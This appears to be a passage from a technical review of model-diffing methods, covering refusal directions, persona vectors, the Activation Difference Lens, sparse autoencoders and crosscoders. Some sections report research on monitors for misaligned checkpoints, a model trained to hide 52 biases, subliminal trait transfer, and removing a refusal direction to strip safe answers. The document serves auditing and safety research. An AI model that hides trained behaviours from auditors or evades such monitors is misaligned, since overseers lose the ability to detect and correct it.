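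These results make a modest drop in a refusal ratio hard to interpret. Elcock and colleagues also took their activations from the end of the input, and their example of a compressed refusal direction had a ratio of 0.87. In the models of Cao and colleagues that kept refusing, the gap between the averages had already shrunk to a median of 0.74 of its original size. This second value also falls when the direction rotates, so the two are not strictly comparable, but they are a reason to compare any ratio with those from fine-tuned versions of the same model whose refusal did not change. Even then, a threshold from one model may not suit another. Versions of Gemma-3-12B kept only 0.42 to 0.50 of their separation, although the share of harmful requests they answered rose by at most 8 points. Versions of Qwen3-32B kept 0.57 to 0.76, although that share rose by 11 to 20 points.

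The near-perfect scores at the end of the request also depended partly on the test data. On requests from collections not used to train the probes, AUC at that position was only 0.83 to 0.96 in the original models. On these requests, the models with weakened refusal kept 0.84 of the separation at the end of the request and 0.46 just before the answer, so the contrast between the two positions remained.

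### Persona vectors

A persona vector is a concept direction for a character trait. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced a method for finding these vectors in *Persona Vectors* (2025). According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method needs only a written description of the trait, from which the model produces contrasting answers. The method can fail if a model refuses to act out a trait, but *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) recovered one such direction by using a vector from a related fine-tuned model.

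Researchers measure a fine-tuning shift by averaging the change in activations over a fixed set of questions and projecting that average onto the concept's vector. Like the last column of the four-point table, the result reflects only movement that the questions share.

Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, describe Chen and colleagues' main finding as a strong correlation between this shift and how strongly the fine-tuned model expressed the trait. Their own experiment gave a similar result. They trained Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, with five levels of wrongness. On 50 neutral questions, the model moved towards dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism, and moved further the more wrong the training answers were. With training on mathematics, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from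 4% to more than 60% across the five levels.

Chen and colleagues also proposed projecting training data onto persona vectors before fine-tuning to flag risky datasets, but this worked less well. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues taught the model the same false facts in two ways, by telling it to assert them or by describing a world in which they were true. Telling the model to assert them misaligned it more for 11 of 12 facts, but the two kinds of data had similar projections on all eight traits. The projections could be used to detect that the data were false, but not to predict how much harm training on them would do.

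Nghiem and colleagues tested how well the shift identifies a misaligned model. They fine-tuned four models on several datasets and used a vector for evil to predict which of 468 checkpoints gave misaligned answers more than 6% of the time. The vector missed 3.7% of the misaligned checkpoints but wrongly flagged 25.5% of the safe ones. A monitor that used seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, missed 1.8% and wrongly flagged 2.0%.

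Much of that advantage comes from the more flexible prediction method used with the seven traits. With the same linear method as the single vector, the traits had a miss rate of 16.6% and a false alarm rate of 21.1%, and their AUC was practically equal to the single vector's (0.936 against 0.939). The choice of directions also mattered, since seven unrelated ones, such as humour and formality, had a miss rate of 36.9% even with the flexible method.

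Harmless training can also move a model a long way along these directions. Nghiem and colleagues paired reckless answers about extreme sports with sensible answers to the same prompts. Training Llama on the sensible answers produced 72% as much movement as training on the reckless ones, although hardly any of the resulting model's answers were misaligned. The vectors also overlap with one another and with other concepts. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) suggests that persona vectors may be partly entangled with refusal, so a shift along one trait's vector does not always mean that trait changed.

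### The sign can depend on the questions

In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) show that even the sign of a projection can depend on the comparison inputs. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on code with hidden security flaws. After fine-tuning with a low-rank adapter, 3.41% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 0.34% after full fine-tuning. They then compared each model's average activation difference with a misalignment direction estimated from misaligned and aligned answers.

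On the answers used to estimate the direction, the cosine was +0.11 for the adapter and −0.10 for full fine-tuning, suggesting that the two methods had moved the model in opposite directions. On 200 independent answers, it ranged from −0.03 to −0.08 for the adapters and was −0.21 for full fine-tuning. The adapters still had higher cosines than full fine-tuning, but because these were negative, they did not support the claim that the adapters moved the model towards misalignment.

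The size of the change also depends on whether it is reported as a raw projection or as a cosine, which divides the projection by the total distance the activations moved. The smallest adapter moved the activations +15.1 units along the direction, and full fine-tuning moved them −16.1. Because full fine-tuning moved the activations about 1.75 times as far overall, its cosine was only −0.10, compared with +0.17 for the adapter.

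A chosen concept may account for only a small part of the change. A cosine of 0.17 means that about 3% of the squared length of the average activation difference lies along the concept's direction. Projecting onto that direction cannot detect the other 97%, so researchers have to examine the difference itself to find out what else changed.

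## What does the average difference between activations reveal?

For a single input, the activation difference is the fine-tuned model's activation minus the base model's, at the same layer and token position:

δ(x) = fine-tuned activation of x − base activation of x

The difference between the fine-tuned and base models' activations on a prompt is a vector, with a direction as well as a size, and researchers can compute it without choosing a concept first. A thousand prompts give a thousand such vectors. The simplest summary of them is their mean, which equals the average fine-tuned activation minus the average base activation. Linear CKA subtracts each model's average before comparing the two, so this mean difference doesn't affect the CKA score.

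In the four-point example, the two methods detect different changes:

| Change to the layer | CKA | Mean difference, all inputs | Positive inputs only | Negative inputs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task coordinate doubled | 0.86 | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| Task coordinate halved | 0.86 | (0, 0) | (−0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) |
| Every point shifted by (3, 0) | 1 | (3, 0) | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Every point rotated 90 degrees | 1 | (0, 0) | (−1, 1) | (1, −1) |

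The mean difference over all inputs, like the average projection onto a concept direction, reveals only the shift because the other movements cancel out. Averaging within each task label reveals a change in every row, but it requires labels or another way to group the inputs.

A simple ratio shows how much of the change the mean represents:

shared part = (length of the mean difference)² / average of (length of each difference)²

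The ratio is 1 if every input moves in the same way and 0 if the movements cancel out. In the example, it is 1 for the shifted layer and 0 for the other three.

### How training can add a constant vector

A low-rank adapter with a rank of one shows how fine-tuning can produce a shared shift. For an input *z*, it adds

b × (a · z)

to the output of the original weights. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), a study of image generators, describes this kind of adapter as a steering vector whose strength depends on the input. The direction *b* is always the same, and only the weight a · z varies. If the weights for three inputs are 1.8, 2 and 2.2, the mean difference at that point in the network is 2b. If half the weights are 2 and half are −2, the mean is zero, although every input has moved.

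*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested whether training can reproduce a known vector. In subliminal learning, a model acquires a trait from another model's apparently unrelated output, such as lists of numbers. The researchers generated number sequences while steering a model with a chosen vector, then fine-tuned a student model on the sequences. For every trait, the similarity between the student's activation shift and the chosen vector exceeded 0.5 within 1,000 training steps, and it exceeded 0.3 when they fine-tuned all the student's weights instead of an adapter. The shift also aligned with randomly chosen vectors, so the vector does not have to represent a meaningful concept.

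### Turning the difference into words

A mean difference is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which a person cannot read directly. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, developed a procedure for interpreting it called the Activation Difference Lens:

1. Run both models on 10,000 texts from a general collection of web pages, unrelated to the fine-tuning.
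2. Record the activations at the middle layer for the first five tokens of each text.
3. Average the differences separately at each of the five positions.
4. Convert each of the five mean vectors into a list of tokens.
5. Steer the fine-tuned model with each vector and read what it writes.

Step 4 uses two existing tools. The first is the Logit Lens. A language model predicts the next token by rescaling its final activation and multiplying it by the unembedding matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The Logit Lens applies the same steps to the mean difference, and the highest-scoring tokens suggest what the vector represents.

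This treats a vector from the middle of the network as if it were already in the form that the output layer uses. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) proposes correcting this by first multiplying the vector by a matrix that estimates how a small change at the middle layer would alter the final activation. The resulting tokens reflect the vector's effect later in the network.

The second tool, Patchscope, uses the model itself to translate the vector into a token. Researchers write a prompt that repeats one word on either side of an arrow, does the same with a second word, and ends with a question mark. They replace the activation at the last position with a scaled copy of the mean difference, using another language model to choose the scale, and record which token the model predicts next. The repetition in the prompt makes the model likely to output a token for whatever that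 position now represents. In tests by Minder and colleagues, Patchscope gave better results than the Logit Lens, perhaps because the vector passes through more of the network before it is converted into a token.

For step 5, they added a scaled mean difference at every token position while the model answered 20 ordinary requests, using the largest scale that kept the text coherent. One of their models had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences. For this model, Patchscope returned "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When they asked the steered model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the reply included a "cozy cat coffee". For a model trained on risky financial advice, the Patchscope tokens included "stocks", "options" and "investments".

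A language model given the training objective classified 20% to 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens as relevant to the training, depending on the type of model tested. These figures somewhat overstate typical relevance because they come from the best position for each model.

### Identifying what a model was trained on

Minder and colleagues applied the method to 33 fine-tuned models, built from seven original models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, for instance about baking cakes. Six had been trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or advice about extreme sports, and such training also makes models misaligned on other subjects. Another six had been trained to give hints about a secret word without revealing it, and the last was the cat-loving model.

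They then gave the results to an agent based on GPT-5, an OpenAI language model, and asked it to work out each model's training objective. A comparison agent received only the models' ordinary answers to the same 20 requests. Some agents could also send a limited number of prompts to both the base and fine-tuned models. A separate model graded each conclusion from 1 to 5. A conclusion generally had to identify the broad subject to get a 2, and specific details to get a higher grade.

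| Information given to the agent | Further prompts allowed | Models with grade 2 or higher | Models with grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Difference Lens | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Activation Difference Lens | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent with the activation results did better without asking any questions than the comparison agent did after asking 50. Using Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, or other models as graders, made no clear difference. The advantage was smallest on the word-guessing models, whose answers to questions readily revealed the game. The thirtyfold gap in the last column is so large mainly because the comparison agent almost never reached a grade of 4, so the gap in the third column is a steadier measure.

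*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) reran the test on three models trained on harmful advice. The Activation Difference Lens averaged 3.55 out of 5, against 1.80 for an agent that could only question the models. Two newer methods that use trained networks to describe activations in words averaged 3.18 and 2.67. The order of the three activation methods is uncertain because the test covered only three models, all fine-tuned from the same 7-billion-weight model, but all three methods did better than questioning alone.

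The signal was still detectable within a much larger change. Minder and colleagues repeated the test on ten models fine-tuned on false facts, but subtracted the activations of the original pre-trained model instead of those of its chat version. The difference therefore included the effects of all the training that had produced the chat model, as well as the later fine-tuning. The signal was weaker, but the agent's grades did not fall significantly.

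### Why use unrelated text?

Comparing activations on neutral text keeps the inputs from revealing what the fine-tuning was about. If an auditor found "cake" in the activation differences on recipes, the word might come from the recipes, whereas on random web pages it is much more likely to come from the fine-tuning.

The disadvantage is that neutral text shows only part of the change. Blasi Núñez and colleagues measured how far activations moved in word-guessing models fine-tuned from four original models. The median squared distance was 2.7 to 5.1 times as large on prompts about the game as on neutral prompts, so the activations moved roughly 1.6 to 2.3 times as far. The mean difference on web text captures spillover from the task and does not describe everything the model does differently when performing it.

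Early tokens are convenient because little or no text comes before them. If every input opens with the same tokens, the activation difference at those positions is the same for all inputs and needs no averaging, because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that these positions, which come before the user's request, were the best places to recover the secret word. Minder and colleagues examined the first 128 positions of web texts and found that later positions generally carried less information about the fine-tuning, although the best position varied between models.

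### What happens when the shift is removed?

A readable vector might still make no difference to the model's predictions. To test this, Minder and colleagues removed the part of the change that lay along the mean difference and kept everything else:

new activation = P × base activation + (I − P) × fine-tuned activation

P is the matrix that projects a vector onto the direction of the mean difference, and I is the identity matrix. In the shifted version of the four-point layer, this replaces each first coordinate with its original value and leaves the second unchanged. That restores the base layer exactly, so the network labels all four inputs correctly again.

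They did this at every token position in three small models, averaging over three sets of false facts. All three models became worse at predicting the next token in the fine-tuning documents. On ordinary web text, the Qwen and Llama models improved. Gemma got slightly worse, but no more than when the researchers replaced its activations along comparison directions. Those directions were differences between pairs of base-model activations, which are a fairer baseline than random vectors because the model may barely use a random direction.

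The researchers conclude that the shift is a form of overfitting. Every document in one of these datasets concerns the same subject, so a model can reduce its loss by representing that subject all the time. Keeping "cake baking" active helps on 40,000 documents about cake baking, and the training does not penalise the model for keeping it active on other text. In two of the three models, removing the shift improved predictions on web text, which supports this account. This does not show that the models had memorised particular documents, which is what overfitting often means. The experiment measured only how well the models predicted text, so it did not test whether they still believed the false facts.

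### Mixing in ordinary text

If the shift arises because the dataset covers only one subject, a more varied dataset should weaken it. Minder and colleagues kept the 40,000 false-fact documents and added between 4,000 and 80,000 ordinary web texts. Even 4,000 web texts made the shift much harder to interpret. With 40,000, no agent averaged a grade above 2, and with 80,000, steering had barely more effect than at baseline.

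The added text also weakened the models' learning of the false facts, particularly in Llama 3.2 1B, where the readable signal disappeared with only 4,000 web texts. This effect was much smaller in the Qwen and Gemma models, which still learned much of the false information even though the mean difference no longer showed it. An auditor therefore cannot treat an uninformative mean difference as evidence that a model has learned nothing unusual.

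Broader fine-tuning also leaves little readable information in the average activation difference. The researchers found minimal traces or none after ordinary chat training, and weaker, partly readable traces in image-and-text models adapted to a particular field.

Safety researchers often test auditing methods on "model organisms", models trained to have a known flaw. If narrow training leaves an unusually obvious shift, a method may pass this test and then fail on a model whose flaw comes from broad training. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated training data as possible while making sure the model still learns the flaw.

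*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with the Activation Difference Lens paper, describes a later method that works better when fine-tuning documents are mixed with web texts. The method compares the models' scores for possible next tokens. At each position in a set of ordinary texts, it lists the tokens whose scores fine-tuning raised most, then counts how often each token appears in the lists. It found more relevant tokens than the Activation Difference Lens at every mixture tested, up to two web texts per fine-tuning document, and agents that used it earned higher grades.

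Kocher and colleagues also tried their method on a model with 70 billion weights that had learned 52 odd biases and was then trained to hide them. The top tokens included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language, and pointed to at least a third of the biases. Comparing output scores now seems the better first step for finding out what a model was trained on. But the token counts don't show which layer changed or provide a vector that researchers can remove or add.

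### One vector for each model

The mean difference can also help to sort fine-tuned models with undocumented training data. *Delta Activations* (Xu, Sethi and colleagues, 2025) represents each model by a single vector, the average activation difference at the last token of the final layer over five generic prompts. One prompt asks the model to complete a task but has only placeholder text in place of the task, and the other four are paraphrases of it. Models with similar training should have similar vectors.

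To test this, they fine-tuned three copies of each of three base models in five fields: law, mathematics, medicine, common sense and programming. Each copy trained on 3,000 different examples. They measured how well the 15 vectors for each base model formed groups with the silhouette score:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here *a* is a model's average distance to the others in its own field, and *b* is its average distance to the models in the nearest other field. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 2.5, the score is 0.6. A score of 1 means perfect grouping, and a negative score means a model is closer to another field than to its own.

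| What represents each model | Average silhouette score |
|---|---|
| Mean activation difference | 0.61 |
| Positions of the most changed weights | 0.19 |
| Meaning of its answers to the same prompts | 0.09 |
| All the adapter's weights | −0.04 |

The activation differences grouped the models far better than the alternatives. But each field had only one source of data, so the groups could reflect a dataset's format as much as its subject. All the mathematics models, for instance, trained on the same kind of grade-school problem. Xu and colleagues also tried five less distinct collections of instructions, including conversations, code and step-by-step reasoning. The score for activation differences fell to 0.41, compared with 0.08 for the models' answers. This suggests the method still works when the subjects overlap, though these collections also differed in format.

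Another test used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. Models trained on three different preference datasets formed very clear groups, with a score of 0.93.

The score changed little when models in the same field had trained on different amounts of data, but it dropped to 0.38 when they had trained with different learning rates. A higher learning rate usually moves a model further, so comparing only the directions of the vectors might reduce this drop.

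The score also depended on the choice of prompt and token. Prompts about specific fields scored only 0.42, apparently because they made all the models respond similarly. Using the first token instead of the last reduced the score from 0.61 to 0.22. The Activation Difference Lens, by contrast, works best on early tokens, but it was tested on different kinds of models. A narrowly trained model may represent its subject from the first token, while a mathematics model may show its specialisation only once it is prompted to respond.

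### Do the differences add up?

Xu and colleagues then asked whether training on two datasets together produces the sum of the two separate changes:

vector for the mixed data ≈ vector for dataset 1 + vector for dataset 2

They compared the vector of a model trained on both datasets with each single-dataset vector and with their sum.

| Mixed training data | Similarity to the first alone | Similarity to the second alone | Similarity to the sum |
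|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and common sense | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| Mathematics and programming | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Common sense and programming | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.65 |

The sum was the closest match for every pair of fields tested, but it improved on the better single vector by only 0.02 to 0.07. If the scores are cosines, about half of the mixed vector's squared length lies outside the direction of the sum. Additivity is therefore a rough tendency, and an auditor could not use it to reliably subtract the effect of one dataset from a model trained on several.

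The vectors can also match a new task to existing models. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a base model on just 20 examples from each field and looked for the nearest group of fully trained models. This identified the right field in 13 of 15 cases. Vector similarity was less useful for choosing which models to merge. Merging the 20 adapters closest to a task averaged 30.3% accuracy on a set of reasoning tests, while merging 20 random ones averaged 34.3%. Merging one close adapter with 19 random ones averaged 36.3%.

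### Separate shifts for groups of inputs

Opposite movements cancel when all the differences are averaged together, as they did when the task coordinate doubled. One solution is to train sparse autoencoders on the individual differences. A simpler one is to average the differences within groups of similar inputs. *Analyzing Fine-tuning Representation Shift for Multimodal LLMs Steering* (Khayatan, Shukor and colleagues, 2025) uses the simpler approach on LLaVA, a language model that can also process images, after fine-tuning it on image captions that emphasised places, colours or sentiments.

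The researchers chose a word, such as "bus", and collected the model's activations at that word in captions for many images. They then sorted the activations into 20 groups with k-means clustering. This algorithm assigns each activation to the nearest group centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The researchers call each centre a concept and use the Logit Lens to describe it in words. Unlike the concept directions used for refusal, these concepts do not come from labelled examples.

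They clustered the fine-tuned model's activations in the same way and paired each original concept with one fine-tuned concept, choosing the pairs to make their overall cosine similarity as high as possible. For each original concept, they also computed a shift vector, which is the mean activation difference over the images in that group. Adding it gives a prediction for the fine-tuned concept:

shifted concept = original concept + shift vector

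Khayatan and colleagues measured success by how many top words the shifted and fine-tuned concepts shared. Most shifted concepts shared more words with their fine-tuned partners than the original concepts did, but the recovery was only partial, and the researchers do not give an exact share. In an earlier version of the study, which used a different language model, many concepts came close to a 100% match. In five examples from the supplement, shifting raised the concept's cosine similarity to its fine-tuned partner from 0.60–0.72 to 0.90–0.99. These examples show the method at its best and may not be typical.

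The arithmetic makes this success less surprising than it first appears. Since a K-means centre is the average of its members, adding their mean difference gives

average base activation + (average fine-tuned activation − average base activation) = average fine-tuned activation

The shifted concept is therefore the average fine-tuned activation of the images that the base model grouped together. It will match a fine-tuned concept if the fine-tuned model still groups those images similarly. This also explains why adding the shift vector at its original length worked about as well as any other scale. The experiment shows that many groups remained similar after fine-tuning, but researchers need the fine-tuned model's activations to compute the shift.

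Recovery should fail where fine-tuning splits a group or merges it with another. Khayatan and colleagues found that some concepts emerged or disappeared during training, but their one-to-one matching gives every concept a match, even when no good one exists.

Khayatan and colleagues also measured how well the individual differences in each group agreed with the group's shift vector, using their average cosine. The shift vector tended to improve the match more when agreement was higher, with correlations of 0.65 for training on colours, 0.58 for places and 0.45 for sentiments. Recovery was better in deeper layers. In a smaller-scale test on another model, varying the number of groups from 5 to 60 made little difference.

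## Which internal features changed?

Averaging differences within groups prevents opposite changes from canceling out only if the groups are well chosen. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns thousands of directions from a model's activations without groups or labels, and researchers can then measure how much activation along each direction rose or fell after fine-tuning.

### From one distance to a list of changes

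An SAE has two parts. The encoder gives every feature a score for the activation and sets low scores to zero, which usually leaves a few dozen features active out of tens of thousands. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from those few:

activation = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + constant + error

Here f₁ is the strength of feature 1 on this input and d₁ is its direction. Training reduces the error while keeping few features active. An SAE usually has many more features than the layer has coordinates because networks seem to represent more features than they have dimensions by using overlapping directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys the theory behind this. Researchers name each feature by reading the texts on which it is strongest.

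Running the same SAE on both models and subtracting gives

activation difference = (change in f₁) × d₁ + (change in f₂) × d₂ + … + change in error

Suppose an SAE for the four-point layer has four features: "positive" along (1, 0), "negative" along (−1, 0), "first topic" along (0, 1) and "second topic" along (0, −1). The table lists the active features for input C, a negative text on the first topic.

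| Change to the layer | Activation of C | Active features |
|---|---|---|
| None | (−1, 1) | negative 1, first topic 1 |
| Task coordinate doubled | (−2, 1) | negative 2, first topic 1 |
| Task coordinate halved | (−0.5, 1) | negative 0.5, first topic 1 |
| Every point shifted by (3, 0) | (2, 1) | positive 2, first topic 1 |
| Every point rotated 90 degrees | (−1, −1) | negative 1, second topic 1 |

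The list differs in every row, even for a single input. The feature names come from the base model and may not fit the fine-tuned one. For example, after the rotation, the second coordinate encodes the task label, so the feature named "second topic" now marks negative texts.

A readable name is also weak evidence that the model uses a feature. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared trained SAEs with versions whose directions stayed at their random starting values. In one comparison, the random directions explained at most 43% of the variance in the activations, against 81% for the trained ones. But a classifier limited to one feature for detecting a property scored 0.71 with random directions and 0.77 with trained ones.

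### Four tasks in Gemma 3 1B

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) uses an SAE to compare Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model already tuned to follow instructions, with four copies that were each fine-tuned further on a different task. The tasks were MultiNLI (the sentence-pair task also called MNLI), grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K, refusing the harmful requests in WildJailbreak, and calling software tools. Training used 2,000 examples for each of the first three tasks but only 50 for tool calling.

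For each task, Chopra ran held-out examples through a published SAE with 262,144 features that had been trained on the original model. The table gives the average cosine similarity between the original and fine-tuned models at the end of training, first for the raw activations and then for the SAE feature strengths. The model has 26 layers.

| Task | Layer 7, raw | Layer 7, features | Layer 13, raw | Layer 13, features | Layer 22, raw | Layer 22, features |
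|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.992 | 0.830 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| GSM8K | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.993 | 0.909 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.996 | 0.883 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.995 | 0.957 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

Chopra concludes that the features changed substantially even though the activations barely changed. The gap between raw and feature similarity also appeared with smaller dictionaries of 16,384 and 65,536 features. Feature similarity is not just a rescaling of raw similarity, because at layer 22 the WildJailbreak copy had higher raw similarity than the tool-calling copy but much lower feature similarity, although the two comparisons used different texts.

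To find out which kinds of features were involved, Chopra took four steps:

1. Subtract the mean activation difference and find the main directions in which the remaining differences vary.
2. Move the original model's activations a typical distance along each direction and record which features switch on or off.
3. Select the directions that switch unusually many features, and keep the ten features that each one switches most often.
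4. Have a language model sort the published descriptions of those features into seven groups.

The table shows the two largest groups at each layer, or only the largest where several tied for second. "Persona" covers greetings and other conversational phrases, "structure" covers formatting, and "unrelated" covers oddly specific topics.

| Task | Layer 7 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | persona 30%, structure 30% | code 40%, unrelated 30% |
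| GSM8K | unrelated 50% | code 25%, structure 20% |
| WildJailbreak | reasoning 20%, unrelated 20% | reasoning 40%, structure 30% |
| Tool calling | unrelated 40%, code 30% | code 26%, reasoning 18% |

Surprisingly, code features rank at the top for two tasks that involve no programming, and Chopra suggests that fine-tuning reuses them as general scaffolding. But each percentage describes only 10 to 50 features, so the 40% for MultiNLI is four features. The features also switched in response to an artificial nudge, so they may not be the ones that differ between the two models. The method does not show whether training strengthened or weakened a feature, because the sign of each main direction is arbitrary.

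In the cosine table, safety training on WildJailbreak changed the features at layer 22 most, as every other task did. Chopra also reports that safety training, unlike the other tasks, changes early layers most, with 30 switched features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22, but this is an artefact of the counting. Step 3 keeps ten features per direction, so the totals depend only on how many directions passed the cut-off, which was three at layer 7 and one at layer 22.

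### Did the features change, or did the autoencoder fail?

Much of the gap between 0.960 and 0.557 could arise without any major change in what the model represents. Activations at one layer often share a large component that is nearly the same for every input. Suppose this component makes up 90% of their squared length and fine-tuning leaves it alone, while the remaining 10% has a cosine of only 0.6 between the two models. The overall cosine is then about

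0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.96

Subtracting the original model's average activation from both sets of activations would reveal this change without an SAE.

Thresholds can also magnify small movements. In Chopra's SAEs, a feature's strength is zero until its score passes a threshold, and then it equals the score. If two features have a threshold of 5 and their scores go from (5.1, 4.9) to (4.9, 5.1), their strengths go from (5.1, 0) to (0, 5.1). The cosine between the old and new scores is 0.999, but the cosine between the old and new strengths is 0. Such swaps are more likely in a very large dictionary, where several features may be near-duplicates.

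The SAE may also describe the fine-tuned activations badly, because it learned from the original model. Chopra says that a frozen SAE guarantees that any change in its output reflects a real change in the representation. It does guarantee that the activations moved, but the features may still be a poor description of how they moved. Three controls would settle most of this:

- Report the SAE's reconstruction error on the original and fine-tuned activations for the same inputs. Chopra gives no such figure for the fine-tuned copies.
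- Move the original activations just as far in unrelated directions and recompute the feature similarity. If it also falls to about 0.56, the low score reflects the SAE's sensitivity and not the task.
- Retrain the SAE briefly on activations from both models and check whether the divergence remains.

The reconstruction check takes little compute. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) ran it on Gemma 3 1B after pruning, which sets some of a model's weights to zero. The official SAE left 1.1% of the variance unexplained in the intact model and 1.5% to 7.7% in the pruned versions. Retraining an SAE can also take little compute. *SAEs (usually) transfer between base and chat models* adapted an SAE for Mistral-7B to the chat version with 5 million tokens, compared with 800 million for training one from scratch. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues use this kind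 of retraining as a measurement, by fine-tuning the SAE along with the model and looking at which features change.

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) measured reconstruction error in six pairs of base and chat models. Switching from web text to chat data raised the unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching from the base to the chat model added another 2% to 3%. On roughly one in seven tokens, the two models' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. Of the features active in either model on those tokens, only 10% to 50% were active in both. They conclude that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features are active and does not create new ones.

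That makes it unlikely that SAEs fail completely on ordinary chat tuning, but it does not validate Chopra's figures, which come from other models and SAEs. On the selected tokens, the squared reconstruction error was still 30% to 70% as large as the squared distance between the two models' activations, so a list of changed features could miss much of the change. The overlap figure also needs the control with unrelated movements, since any movement of that size might replace many of the active features.

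Their evidence on refusal is stronger. In the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, they combined the 64 features most specific to harmful requests into one direction. Removing that direction from the model's activations cut the share of safe answers from 100% to about 10%. Doing the same with features chosen from the base model's activity cut it only to about 70%, and the two sets of 64 shared just five features. So a dictionary learned from the base model contained directions that control refusal in the chat model.

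### Crosscoders

An SAE trained on one model will describe the other in the first model's terms. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, avoid this with a crosscoder, which trains on both models at once. Its encoder takes the two activations for the same input and computes a single list of feature strengths. Each feature has two decoder vectors, *b* for the base model and *t* for the fine-tuned one:

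base activation ≈ f₁b₁ + f₂b₂ + …

fine-tuned activation ≈ f₁t₁ + f₂t₂ + …

Training minimises the two squared errors plus a sparsity penalty:

penalty = λ × sum over features of f × (‖b‖ + ‖t‖)

The number λ sets the weight of the L1 penalty, which grows in proportion to a feature's strength and to the lengths of its vectors.

A feature is shared if its two vectors have similar lengths, and it is exclusive to one model if the other model's vector is close to zero. The angle between *b* and *t* shows whether a shared feature has changed direction. The relative length and angle resemble the separation ratio and angle of a concept direction, but nobody has to choose the features in advance.

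Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and of its base model. The features formed three clear clusters, one shared by both models and one exclusive to each, with between four and five thousand features in each exclusive cluster. Nearly all the shared features pointed in the same direction in both models, but for a few thousand the two directions had low or even negative similarity, perhaps because the fine-tuned model uses an old concept in a new way. Lindsey and colleagues could not readily interpret most of the exclusive features.

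### False exclusive features

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) identifies two ways the sparsity penalty can make a shared feature look exclusive to one model.

In complete shrinkage, the penalty removes a feature's weaker vector. Suppose a feature has strength 1 and contributes a vector of length *c* to one model's activation. The crosscoder chooses a length *w* to minimise

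(c − w)² + λw

The best choice is w = c − λ/2, or zero if c is smaller than λ/2. With λ = 0.4, a contribution of 1 in the fine-tuned model gets a vector of length 0.8, while a contribution of 0.15 in the base model gets no vector. The feature then looks new, although the base model already had a weak version of it.

In latent decoupling, one shared concept splits into separate features for each model. The penalty for a shared feature, f × (‖b‖ + ‖t‖), equals the combined penalty for a base-only feature and a fine-tuned-only feature that are active on the same inputs. Training therefore does not favor the shared feature.

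To detect shrinkage and decoupling, Minder and colleagues take a feature that seems exclusive to the fine-tuned model and find the multiple of its fine-tuned vector that best fits the base model's activations. They do the same for the fine-tuned model's activations, then divide the base model's multiple by the fine-tuned model's. A ratio near 0 means the feature is exclusive, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it. Running the test separately on the crosscoder's error and on its reconstruction shows which problem occurred, because shrinkage leaves the feature in the error, while decoupling leaves it in the reconstruction, represented by other features.

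They applied this test to the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. The standard crosscoder had labelled 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat model, and most of them failed the test.

Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, studied a different fault. In models similar to Claude 3 Sonnet, exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to several unrelated things. The researchers reproduced the high activity using artificial data with 700 true features and room for 1,024, but not with 450 true features and room for 4,096. A shared feature reduces the error in two models at once, so when room is limited, the crosscoder learns an exclusive feature only if it covers more inputs.

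### Two repairs

Minder and colleagues replace the penalty with BatchTopK, a rule that keeps only the strongest features across a batch of inputs. Without a direct penalty on vector length, training puts little pressure on the crosscoder to shrink weak vectors to zero. The limit on how many features are kept also discourages using two for one concept. Most of the chat-only features in this version passed the test, including features for false statements by the user, questions about the model's own feelings, and several kinds of refusal.

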